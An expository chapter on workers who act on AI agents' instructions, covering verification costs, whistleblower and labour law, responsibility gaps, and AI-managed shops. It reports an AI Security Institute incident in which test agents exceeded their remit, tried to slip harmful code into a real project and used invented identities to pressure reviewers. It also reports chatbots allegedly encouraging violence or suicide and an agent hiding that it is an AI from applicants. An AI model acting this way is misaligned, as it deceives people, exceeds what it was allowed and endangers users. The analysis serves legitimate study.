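In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a more serious case. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were disabled. In July staff noticed unusual data transfers and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to the institute's account quoted by Pinsent Masons, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

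The agent did have a principal, but it had gone far beyond what the institute wanted. The maintainer could not have known this, but he didn't need to, because other people could examine the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) tells how Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code was dangerous. Demir began to doubt his conclusion when one account argued with him and a second supported the first. He didn't realise that both belonged to an AI agent. He then tested the code separately and found that he had been right.

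Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes the agent as replying, "I don't think your warning is fair". The agent in Shambaugh's case had likewise accused him of prejudice. A person who checks instructions should expect such complaints and consider whether they have merit, since reviewers are sometimes unfair. But even a fair complaint about the reviewer is not evidence that the code is safe.

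Agreement among several accounts isn't much better evidence if one agent could be running them all. The Arup employee had this problem on his video call, where several familiar faces seemed to accept the request. If five colleagues each know about a payment, that is strong evidence that it is genuine, but five images from the same fraudster are no better than one. Demir's test helped because he could run the code and see what it did, without depending on anyone in the argument. Tests like this aren't always available, since nobody can tell from a bank account number whether the finance chief wants money sent there.

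### When a check is worth making

Checks take time, so people can't check everything. A check is worth making when

*b* × *d* × *L* > *C*,

where *b* is the chance that the instruction is bad, *d* is the chance that the check catches a bad instruction, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *C* is the cost of checking, including any harm from the delay.

Suppose a clerk gets an instruction to pay £40,000 to a new supplier, and one in 500 such instructions is fraudulent. Calling her manager on a known number would catch 90% of the frauds and cost £5 in staff time. On average the call would save 0.002 × 0.9 × £40,000 = £72, so she should make it. For a payment of £500 it would save only 90p, so she should pay without calling. The call is worthwhile for payments above about £2,800.

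If she replied to the message instead of calling, a fraudster would confirm it, so she might catch only 5% of frauds. The reply would save £4 on average. If waiting for the answer also cost £5, the reply wouldn't be worth sending.

A check can also fail because the person checking asks the wrong question. On the day Moffatt used the chatbot, Moffatt also phoned Air Canada, and an employee estimated the reduced fare. Nothing in the evidence showed that they discussed applying for it after the flight, so the call didn't correct the chatbot's mistake.

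The rule requires more checking when the source is less trustworthy. If the instruction comes from an agent that nobody is accountable for, and one in 20 of its payment requests is fraudulent, a call saves £22.50 on average even for a payment of £500. The clerk should then check payments that she would make without question if her manager requested them.

A fraudster who knows that the clerk doesn't check payments under £2,800 can ask for sixteen payments of £2,500, so the clerk should apply the threshold to the total going to a new recipient. Even if Arup's employee had put the chance of fraud at only one in 100,000, a call that would catch 90% of frauds would still have been worth about $230 for the whole sum.

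The clerk will usually have to guess *b* and *d*, and her guesses may be poor. The rule is still useful because the guesses often don't need to be accurate. For the £40,000 payment, the call would be worth making even if she had overestimated the chance of fraud tenfold.

### Too many referrals

If everyone followed the rule separately, they could still send one supervisor more questions than she can answer well. Each question leaves her less attention for the others, and the person asking doesn't see that effect.

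Suppose agents send a warehouse 1,000 instructions each day, ten of them bad, and a supervisor has 100 minutes to review the ones that porters refer to her. The porters have some ability to spot bad instructions, so they refer the most suspicious first. The table shows, with invented figures, how many bad instructions she catches.

| Instructions referred | Bad ones among them | Time for each | Share of bad ones she catches | Bad ones caught |
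|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 5 minutes | 90% | 5.4 |
| 200 | 9 | 30 seconds | 40% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6 seconds | 10% | 1 |

When the porters refer every instruction to her, she sees all the bad ones but approves nearly all of them. Her approval may even do harm, because a porter who would have hesitated now thinks someone has checked the instruction.

The warehouse could let porters decide minor cases themselves, group similar questions so that the supervisor answers them once, or give her more time. It could also make the agents' owners bear some of the cost. If one agent sends most of the instructions that porters query, the company should fix or remove the agent and not just hire another supervisor.

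Asking a person for guidance also doesn't make an agent safer if the person is too uninterested to give any. When Shambaugh's agent told its operator that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reaction to its article, the operator only told it to act more professionally.

### Protection for people who report

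People may lose their jobs for reporting a bad instruction, but the law protects some of them. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the statute or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the breach or danger exists, and can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

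These protections cover only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If a scheduling agent tells a porter in a Californian warehouse to block a fire exit, the statute does not protect him. He would have to rely on the state's general labour law, which forbids employers to punish workers for reporting what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law or for refusing to take part in one.

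The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors, volunteers and job applicants. It protects those who learn through their work of a breach of EU law in certain fields and have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. Since 2 August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. People may report inside the organisation or go directly to a public authority. They can usually go to the press only if the authorities have failed to act in time, if the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would be futile or expose them to retaliation. If an employer then dismisses someone who reported, the employer has to prove it had another good reason.

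The directive doesn't cover every bad instruction. Some of the AI Act's duties haven't taken effect, so nobody can report a breach of them yet. An instruction can also be harmful without breaching EU law in any of the listed fields. A self-employed errand worker who suspects that an agent is helping a burglar should tell the police, but the directive may not protect him if the marketplace then closes his account.

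Such laws mainly cover retaliation by employers and others with power over someone's work, so they offer little help against an attack by a stranger's AI agent, like the one on Shambaugh.

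## Who is responsible when a person carries out a machine's instruction

A worker may check a task as well as he can, find nothing wrong, and later learn that he helped an AI agent commit fraud. The victims will want someone to answer for it. The agent can't, the person who set it running may say he never asked for fraud, and the developer may say nobody could have predicted it. The worker is then the only one left to hold responsible, even though he didn't know he was taking part in a fraud.

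### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one appears to meet the usual conditions of responsibility. Andreas Matthias pointed out in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could have predicted, and Matthias concluded that neither can then be held responsible. Society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover.

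Matthias's argument seems to require too much foresight. A man who lets a tiger loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but he is responsible for the bite because he knew it might attack someone. Someone who gives an AI agent a credit card and no limits may be similarly responsible if he knows that such agents sometimes break the law. The argument is stronger when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm, or when everyone took sensible precautions.

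An AI agent that works through people complicates the problem because a person performs the last step. If that person knew what he was helping with, he is responsible, whoever else may be, so there is no responsibility gap. If he didn't know, the gap remains, but people may blame him anyway because he is the one they can find.

### Innocent agents and wilful blindness

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) examines how UK criminal law would treat people who take tasks from an AI agent through an online marketplace. Much depends on whether they are innocent agents, people whom someone else uses to commit a crime without their knowledge. In an old English case that Krook describes, a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife, because she did not know the apple was poisoned.

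If a person tells an AI agent to commit a crime and the agent uses an unwitting worker to do it, that person is in Saunders's position. But if the agent came up with the crime on its own, nobody is legally in that position, because software isn't a legal person and can't have a guilty mind in the legal sense.

The worker's own guilt depends mostly on what he knew or intended, which is the mental element of the offence. Krook cites *Johnson v Youden* (1950), in which the court held that someone who helps with an offence must at least know the essential facts that make it one, but doesn't need to know that those facts amount to a crime. So a worker who understands exactly how a pyramid scheme pays its members can't defend himself by saying he thought it was legal.

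Wilful blindness lies between knowledge and ignorance. Suppose a courier notices that a customer has used three different names, suspects fraud, and doesn't ask because he would rather not know. A court may treat him as if he knew. Another courier who never reads the names is careless, but he isn't wilfully blind, because he suspected nothing. The law therefore gives some protection to people who don't notice things, and an agent could exploit this by giving each worker very little to notice.

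### A pyramid scheme made of lawful tasks

In Krook's main example, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and leaves it to work. The agent designs a pyramid scheme, in which members pay to join and earn money mainly by recruiting others. It hires people online to set up a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. Within weeks the scheme has weekly meetings and a small cult religion, which the agent invented to inspire its followers. When the user comes back, they are shocked.

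Suppose that each member pays £100 to join, receives £50 per recruit, and finds five recruits, for a profit of £150. But about 80% of the members are always in the newest layer and have lost their £100, and the twelfth round of recruiting would need 244 million people. Anyone who sees the payment rules can work this out, but most of the people the agent hires won't see them. The table shows one way the agent might divide the work.

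| Hired person's task | What he can see | When he should ask questions |
|---|---|---|
| Register the company | The names of its owner and directors | At once, if nobody will name the owner or if the agent wants to use his name |
| Arrange the finances | Joining fees coming in and recruitment payments going out | As soon as he finds that the company sells nothing |
| Book a room | A date and the number of guests | Probably never |
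| Host the meetings | A script telling guests to pay and bring friends | When he first reads the script |
| Forward payments | Strangers' money arriving in his own account | Before he agrees |

Failing to ask a question that one ought to ask isn't necessarily a crime. The host may be naive at the first meeting, but if guests at the third complain that they have lost their savings and he carries on without asking why, he is at least close to wilful blindness. The person arranging the finances has less excuse, because he already has the essential facts.

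But an agent may not need a person for that job. In Krook's example, the agent draws up the accounting structure itself, and it could probably do most of the other paperwork. It needs people mainly for physical tasks, like booking and preparing a room, and these often reveal the least about the plan.

According to Krook's table, neither the user nor the developer would be criminally liable, because neither intended a crime. The agent can't be liable either. Only the hired people, who each did a small part of the work, might be, depending on what they knew.

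This result holds only if the user is innocent throughout. If he discovers the scheme and lets it run for another week because the money is good, he is no longer innocent. Krook also assumes in the table that every offence requires intent. Under UK consumer law, running a pyramid scheme is an offence even without proof of intent, though people who took proper precautions have a defence. A prosecutor might therefore have a case against a user who never intended the scheme, if a court treated it as his business.

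Krook makes similar tables for four other situations, including an anonymous user and a team of agents, for 20 outcomes in all. He counts one in which someone is clearly liable, ten that depend on matters such as knowledge or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. This count makes the gap look bigger than it is. Five of the nine are for the AI agent, which can never be liable, and a crime needs only one guilty person. If a court convicts a user who ordered a bank robbery, there is no gap even though the agent isn't liable.

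### Suspicious tasks on RentAHuman

Krook treats RentAHuman, the marketplace where agents can hire people, as proof that this kind of arrangement is possible. Mehta and Deshkumar tried to measure how many of the tasks there were suspicious. Two people independently judged whether each of the 303 listings in their sample was relevant to security. They discussed the 24 they disagreed about, and treated a listing as harmless if they still couldn't agree.

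Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the suspicious listings into six categories. Twelve involved gathering or verifying information, eight account fraud, five manipulation of social media, five abuse of referral bonuses, four impersonation and one getting around a login check. The total is 35, about 12% of all listings. But when they tested some simple rules for detecting abuse, they counted 51 abusive listings, about 17%, and they don't explain the difference.

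Even the lower figure depends on a broad idea of what is suspicious. The examples include phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours and bringing a man a cold soft drink in Barcelona. These tasks may have been innocent, but the worker couldn't tell because he didn't know what they were for. Mehta and Deshkumar also cite earlier studies that found abuse in about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com, where people hire people, so their own results don't show that a marketplace for agents attracts more abuse.

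The platform's own figures are much larger than anything the researchers measured. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers and 4.8 million visits. Its homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties", but the researchers could find only 303. One listing could seek hundreds of workers, and the 303 listings offered exactly 12,049 places in total, so the homepage was probably counting places. Only 37 listings had the status "completed", and 35 of those recorded no worker as hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some requesters get the work done at the application stage and then don't pay. One of the researchers applied for a task, did it, sent proof and was never accepted or paid, but one test isn't enough to tell how common this is.

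More than half of the listings came from the site's first five days, when many people were probably just trying it out. The researchers couldn't read private messages, and a listing posted through a software channel might still have been a person's idea. So the study is evidence that someone offered money for dubious tasks, but it doesn't show how often workers carried them out or whether an agent ever planned one by itself.

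### Encouragement from a chatbot

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. According to Krook, Sarai replied "That's very wise" when he told it that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen.

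The chatbot didn't give Chail the idea of killing the Queen. Hilliard (2023), the judge in *R v Chail*, found that he had thought of it earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. He bought the crossbow in November and joined Replika on 2 December. Sarai, his Replika chatbot, then told him that he wasn't mad, and reassured him when he asked about acting sooner than planned. It also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail later told the police that he had remembered this while hiding in the grounds and had given himself up because of it, and Hilliard accepted this. The chatbot may therefore have both encouraged him and helped to stop him.

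One psychiatrist thought that Chail's loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to encouragement, and another thought that the chatbot may have strengthened his intentions. Krook writes that the judge, Hilliard, found that the encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but Hilliard's remarks contain no such finding. Hilliard accepted that Chail was psychotic by the day of the crime but held that his responsibility was "still significant". He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, beginning in a secure hospital, with a further five years on licence.

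Chail was responsible for the crime itself, so any gap in responsibility concerned the chatbot's encouragement. A friend who said the same things, meaning to encourage him, might have been guilty as an accessory. Krook cites a 1997 appeal in which the court thought a husband could give enough encouragement by replying "oh goody" when another man said he was going to kill the husband's wife. A chatbot can't be an accessory, and Chail's sentencing didn't address whether the company behind it should be held responsible for what the chatbot wrote.

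Several American families have since sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots did more than encourage users. In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. He alleges that the chatbot Gemini sent Jonathan on imaginary "missions", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lawsuit alleges Google chatbot was behind a user's delusions and death* (2026). On one of these, Jonathan allegedly went armed to an area near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck and destroy it along with any witnesses. No truck came, and he later died by suicide. The lawsuit also alleges that Jonathan asked whether this was role-play and that Gemini dismissed his doubt, according to *Gavalas vs Gemini* in the Indian Express.

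In *Google Gemini accused of coaching user to suicide in new lawsuit*, Mekelburg, Metz and Arroyo report on what appears to be the first wrongful-death suit over Gemini. Google said that Gemini had told the user it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

Other suits make similar claims. One alleges that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" to help a North Carolina woman murder her husband (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). In another, a couple allege that Gemini on a school laptop "coached" their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plot (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). A third alleges that ChatGPT fed the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who died by suicide (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*).

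These are allegations, and lawyers quote the parts of a long conversation that help their clients. In Chail's case, anyone who read only "That's very wise" would not know that the chatbot had also told him to live. But civil suits may provide some accountability where criminal law doesn't. Jonathan Gavalas's father accuses Google of designing a dangerous product and failing to warn people about it, and he can try to prove this without showing that anyone at Google wanted his son harmed.

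### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who serves as a moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, by taking the blame for something he had little control over.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open, letting cooling water drain away, and the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made a mistake, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe that started the accident.

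In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

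Elish describes how the public assigns blame, not who is legally liable, and she doesn't claim that blame always falls on the operator. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the software. Misplaced blame seems more likely in the first days after an accident, when a journalist can name the driver but nobody has examined the code.

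A person hired by an agent usually has even less control than the Uber driver, who could at least brake. Krook points out that if the user is anonymous, the hired person may be the only human the police can identify, and they may have a strong incentive to find some way to hold him responsible. The victims of the pyramid scheme could all describe the host, but none would have met the user. A fair investigation would therefore consider what each person could see and change, not just who was present.

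### Whether strict liability would help

Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired people when the risk is common knowledge, meaning they could be liable without having intended the harm or been careless. For users, he compares AI agents to dangerous animals. The UK's Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for harm it does, and Krook would similarly hold users liable if they lost control of an agent they knew to be dangerous. He admits that this may not help when an agent has never misbehaved before.

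The proposal is reasonable for many users. The user chooses the agent, receives its profits and can switch it off. The user in the pyramid example could have capped the agent's spending or made it ask him before it hired anyone. He could also buy insurance. But the Animals Act covers compensation rather than punishment, and it is easier to justify making him repay the scheme's victims than giving him a criminal record for something he never wanted.

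The case for strict liability is weaker for hired people, and Krook himself mostly describes a milder rule for them. He suggests that courts may come to expect them to take reasonable care, for example by making enquiries before accepting a huge money transfer. A careful worker would be safe under that rule but not under strict liability.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 10,000 errands are part of a crime, that the police trace the worker in half of those cases, and that the fine is £1,000. A worker who never checks then pays an average of £5 per errand in fines. If a check takes £2 worth of his time and exposes 60% of the criminal errands, his average fine falls to £2. Strict liability therefore gives him a reason to check, since he saves £3 in fines for £2 of time. But even if every worker makes this check, 40 criminal errands still get past it, and 20 workers are fined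 £1,000 each after doing everything they reasonably could.

If the law fined only workers who had skipped the check, checking would save a worker the full £5. Workers would then have a stronger reason to check, and careful ones would pay nothing. Strict liability does spare courts from deciding who was careful, and it might push workers to look for warning signs that no court would have thought to mention. But if a task shows no warning signs, as with booking a room, strict liability can't help the worker choose better and can only make him demand more money or stop taking such work.

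Limiting the rule to commonly known risks doesn't solve this. Even if everyone knows that agents sometimes commit fraud, a worker can't tell from that whether this agent is committing fraud now. The people who need £20 for an errand may also be the last to hear about a risk that judges and journalists consider obvious.

A marketplace can detect abusive listings more easily than a worker can. Mehta and Deshkumar's seven simple rules, such as looking for requests to move the conversation to another app, flagged all 51 listings they counted as abusive and only one harmless listing. They wrote the rules after classifying the listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new listings, and a fraudster could reword his request. Still, a marketplace can compare thousands of listings and notice when one account is posting several parts of the same plan, while each worker sees only his own task.

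## Employees with an AI manager

An employee has agreed in advance to follow instructions for as long as the job lasts and usually can't pick which ones, whereas a worker who takes errands from an AI agent on a marketplace can turn down the next one. The best-known employees with an AI manager work in a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where the research company Andon Labs is testing whether AI agents can run a business and manage its staff.

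### The shop and the café

Andon Labs rented a shop for three years, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website written in Luna's voice, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day about prices, stock and staff schedules, most of them without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck.

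News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes how Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and held about 20 interviews over Google Meet with its camera off. When one applicant mentioned the camera, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face. But it did not always tell people who didn't ask. The Next Web quotes Luna's explanation that disclosing this in a job listing "would confuse candidates" and put off good ones. That may well be true, but the people it would put off include those who would rather not have an AI manager.

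Scheduling went badly at first. SFist (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule any staff for the opening. People also had to intervene when an approved work schedule broke labour law.

The café opened in mid-April under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona hires the baristas and handles nearly everything else except making and serving the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also often messaged baristas when they were off duty, according to PC Gamer.

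The shop's workers are legally employed by Andon Labs, not Luna, and the company guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and then adding "For now."

One worker told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, in the Russian magazine Profile, relays an interview with an employee who said he was there because he needed a job. He found the arrangement distasteful and hoped it would not spread. These reactions are compatible, since people can dislike having a manager who is easy on them. They also come from a tiny staff in a widely publicized experiment, so they are weak evidence of how people would feel in an ordinary warehouse.

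### The dismissal

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced what it believed was the first dismissal of a human employee by an AI boss. The company's complaint was that the worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports, although some accounts describe the worker as absent. The company's announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, names Claude Opus 4.8 as the model that the AI boss, Luna, was using. The Next Web instead names Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in use when the shop opened.

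Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a formal warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes logs in which the worker promised to arrive at 10:45 and Luna replied that this was "no problem at all". The worker clocked in at 11:08.

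Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning, because no earlier formal step was on file. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna had been giving escalating warnings for months, but that seems inconsistent with this log entry. A manager at the company then told Luna that formal conversations had already taken place, and asked whether the worker was really the right fit. Profile reports that Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, conceded that this was a leading question. Luna recommended parting ways with the worker only after being asked it. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

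Without the manager's prompts, the worker would probably have kept the job longer, and Andon Labs was free to reject the AI's recommendation, so it would be misleading to say that the AI fired this worker in the way a foreman might. The company replayed the case with seven leading models and concluded that the most advanced would have reached the same verdict. If the replay included the leading question, it may show mainly that these models tend to agree with whoever prompts them.

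In this case the human manager influenced the machine, whereas people usually worry that the manager will approve whatever the machine recommends. The risk here is that a manager who wants to get rid of someone could keep adding facts and questions until the agent recommends dismissal, and then tell the worker that the AI had decided. Nothing suggests that Andon Labs did this, and Petersson says a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. But a worker in that position would find it hard to discover whose judgment had led to his dismissal.

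### Whose direction it is

Employees have a legal duty to obey their employer's lawful and reasonable directions. In a 1938 case about Australian dock workers, *R v Darling Island Stevedoring*, Justice Owen Dixon explained that a command must relate to the job, involve nothing illegal and be reasonable. Section 2856 of California's Labor Code similarly requires employees to substantially comply with their employer's directions about their work, unless obeying would be impossible or unlawful, or would impose "new and unreasonable burdens".

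A direction can be reasonable in this sense and still be silly. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 left over on the shop floor. An employee told to arrange them on a shelf may think it a terrible idea, but she should do it because it is lawful shop work. A barista could refuse an instruction to cook eggs in an oven where they are likely to explode.

Luna's directions bind the shop's staff only because they count as the employer's directions, as do the messages on the porter's screen. Andon Labs put Luna in charge of the rota, so the staff can't treat the rota as a suggestion. For the same reason, Andon Labs can't disown an instruction from Luna just because nobody at the company thought of it.

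Luna's leniency should then count as the company's too. If "no problem at all" was the employer's message, the late worker had the employer's word that arriving at 10:45 that morning was acceptable. A company can't fairly treat its AI manager's orders as its own but dismiss the manager's leniency as a malfunction. The worker still wouldn't be entitled to keep arriving late indefinitely, since an employer can stop tolerating something if it gives clear notice. But the conversations that Andon Labs says took place become more important, because Luna's messages had given the worker little reason to expect trouble.

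How much this protects a job depends on where the worker lives. Swedish employers need objective grounds to dismiss someone, so a barista at the café could argue that Mona had approved what the barista did. Most employment in California is at will, so an employer can end it without giving a reason, though not for certain forbidden reasons. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the state's Supreme Court allowed a man to sue over his claim that the company had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. An employee fired for refusing an AI manager's order to commit a crime could presumably sue on the same basis. An employee who refused a merely unreasonable order might lose her job even if she had no duty to obey it.

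Whether an instruction is reasonable can depend on the circumstances, as the sharpest one in the published logs shows. An employee who was alone in the shop wrote, "heading out to the store, back soon". Luna replied "STOP, please do not leave" and told the employee to turn around if they had already left. Telling someone not to leave a shop open and unstaffed is normally reasonable. But for shifts of more than five hours, employers in California generally have to provide a 30-minute meal break, free of all duties, as well as shorter paid rest breaks. If the employee was taking one of these breaks, the order was probably unlawful, and the real mistake was scheduling only one person that day.

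### Refusing dangerous work

A Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, gives American employees a narrow federal right to refuse dangerous work. An employer may not punish someone who refuses in good faith and has no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person would have to see a real risk of death or serious injury, and there must be too little time to remove the danger through the usual legal channels, such as an inspection. Where possible, the employee must also have asked the employer to correct the danger and failed to get it corrected.

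The Supreme Court upheld this regulation in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). Whirlpool's factory in Marion, Ohio, had a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell from overhead conveyors. A maintenance worker fell through the screen and died. Less than two weeks later, a foreman ordered two others to work on it, and they refused. The company sent them away without pay for the remaining six hours of their shift and gave them written reprimands. The Court held that the Labor Department could protect such workers. It also noted that an employee who refuses risks a court later finding him unreasonable, and that the regulation does not require employers to pay people for work they declined to do.

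Suppose a program sends the porter's forklift down an aisle where a loaded rack is leaning over. The rack could kill him, and no inspector will arrive in time. He reports it, but the screen still shows "Proceed to aisle 4". If the screen is his only way to reach his employer, he has tried and failed to get his employer to correct the danger. If a supervisor is standing 20 metres away, a court may well expect him to ask her too. The regulation applies equally whether a foreman or a program chose the route, because it depends on the danger and on what the employee did about it.

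A harmful pace is harder to refuse. Moving boxes too fast might ruin the porter's back over a year, but on any one afternoon there is still time to call an inspector, so the regulation will rarely protect him if he slows down. He has a better case if the program allows so little time for each trip that he has to take corners fast enough that the truck could tip over. Even then he doesn't have to refuse the whole job, because he can drive the route at a safe speed and let the program record him as late.

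If an employee gets hurt at work, workers' compensation will usually pay him something but prevent him from suing his employer. A claim against the company that supplied the AI manager may then be worth more to him. *From Hire to Fire* argues that suppliers, as well as the businesses that use their products, may be liable when an AI system makes harmful decisions without human oversight.

Employees who refuse together have broader protection. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven men who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, without considering whether the cold was life-threatening. Federal labour law covers most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, even if they have no union. Software usually sets the same pace for every driver in the warehouse, so they have a reason to object together.

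California also regulates pace directly, through a warehouse quota law that took effect in 2022. Employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state may not require a quota that prevents people from taking their breaks, using the bathroom or following safety law, and may not punish anyone for missing such a quota. Suppose a program sets a quota of 480 boxes in eight hours of work, and each box takes a minute to move safely. Two ten-minute rest breaks leave the porter 460 minutes, so he can't reach 480 without skipping breaks or working unsafely. He can stop at 460, and his employer can't lawfully discipline him over the other 20.

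### The Platform Work Directive

The legal scholar Valerio De Stefano (2025) argues that software increases employers' power by building it into automated processes that are hard to examine or contest. The European Union's main response for workers is the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831). It applies to digital labour platforms, such as food delivery companies, which use automated systems to organise paid work that customers request through a website or app. The directive probably doesn't cover the Stockholm café or the porter's warehouse, though it might cover an errand marketplace with workers in Europe.

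The directive requires platforms to have enough people to oversee their automated systems. These overseers must have the training and authority to override the systems' decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect its workers and involve their representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must act, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use.

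Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or make another decision that would harm the worker as much. Software may still assign jobs and set delivery times. Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and discuss it with a contact person. For the most serious decisions, the platform must give them written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If a worker asks for a review of a decision, the platform must reply with reasons within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate the worker.

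The directive also forbids platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on employed workers or endanger their health. A courier could rely on this to complain about delivery deadlines that he can meet only by running red lights. But the provision puts a duty on the platform, and does not expressly allow him to ignore the deadlines.

EU member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. Spain adopted some similar rules in 2021, when it began presuming that delivery riders are employees and required companies to tell workers' representatives how algorithms affect working conditions. If a government misses the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, but can ask the courts to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

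When a decision is reserved for people, it may be unclear how much they have to do. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed. Under EU data protection law, it treated some of the closures as automated decisions because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Andon Labs would easily pass such a test, because its staff knew the worker's record, supplied some of the facts and prompted the recommendation.

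### California's attempts to regulate AI bosses

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, in 2025. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied primarily on such a system, a person would have had to review its output and gather other relevant information. Employers would also have had to notify workers before using these systems to make decisions about their employment. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, partly because he thought its notice requirements were unfocused and would burden businesses using harmless tools.

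A law signed on 30 September 2026 covers dismissal by AI alone, so it doesn't apply to cases like the one at Andon Market, where people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. It also leaves an AI manager free to do most of what leads up to a dismissal, such as setting the rota and recording who arrives late.

The state's privacy regulations go further in one respect. From January 2027, the businesses they cover, mostly large ones, must let workers opt out of some significant decisions in which technology replaces human judgment. But a business need not offer this choice for dismissals if it lets workers appeal to a person. It also need not offer it for assigning work if it uses the technology only for that purpose and the technology works as intended and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. So the porter will often be unable to opt out of having software set his shifts.

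### Refusing an instruction or contesting a decision

The laws written for automated management mostly help workers after something has happened to them. Suppose a delivery platform's program tells a courier one evening to ride through a storm. The EU's Platform Work Directive entitles him to an explanation and to a reasoned reply within two weeks, but he has to decide that evening whether to ride.

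If the worker refuses an instruction and the platform suspends him, the directive gives him more help. A person must have made the decision to suspend him, and he can demand reasons and a review. This protects refusal indirectly, by making it harder to punish. If the reviewer considers whether the instruction was reasonable, he has something close to a right to refuse unreasonable instructions, but a reviewer who considers only whether he refused will uphold the suspension.

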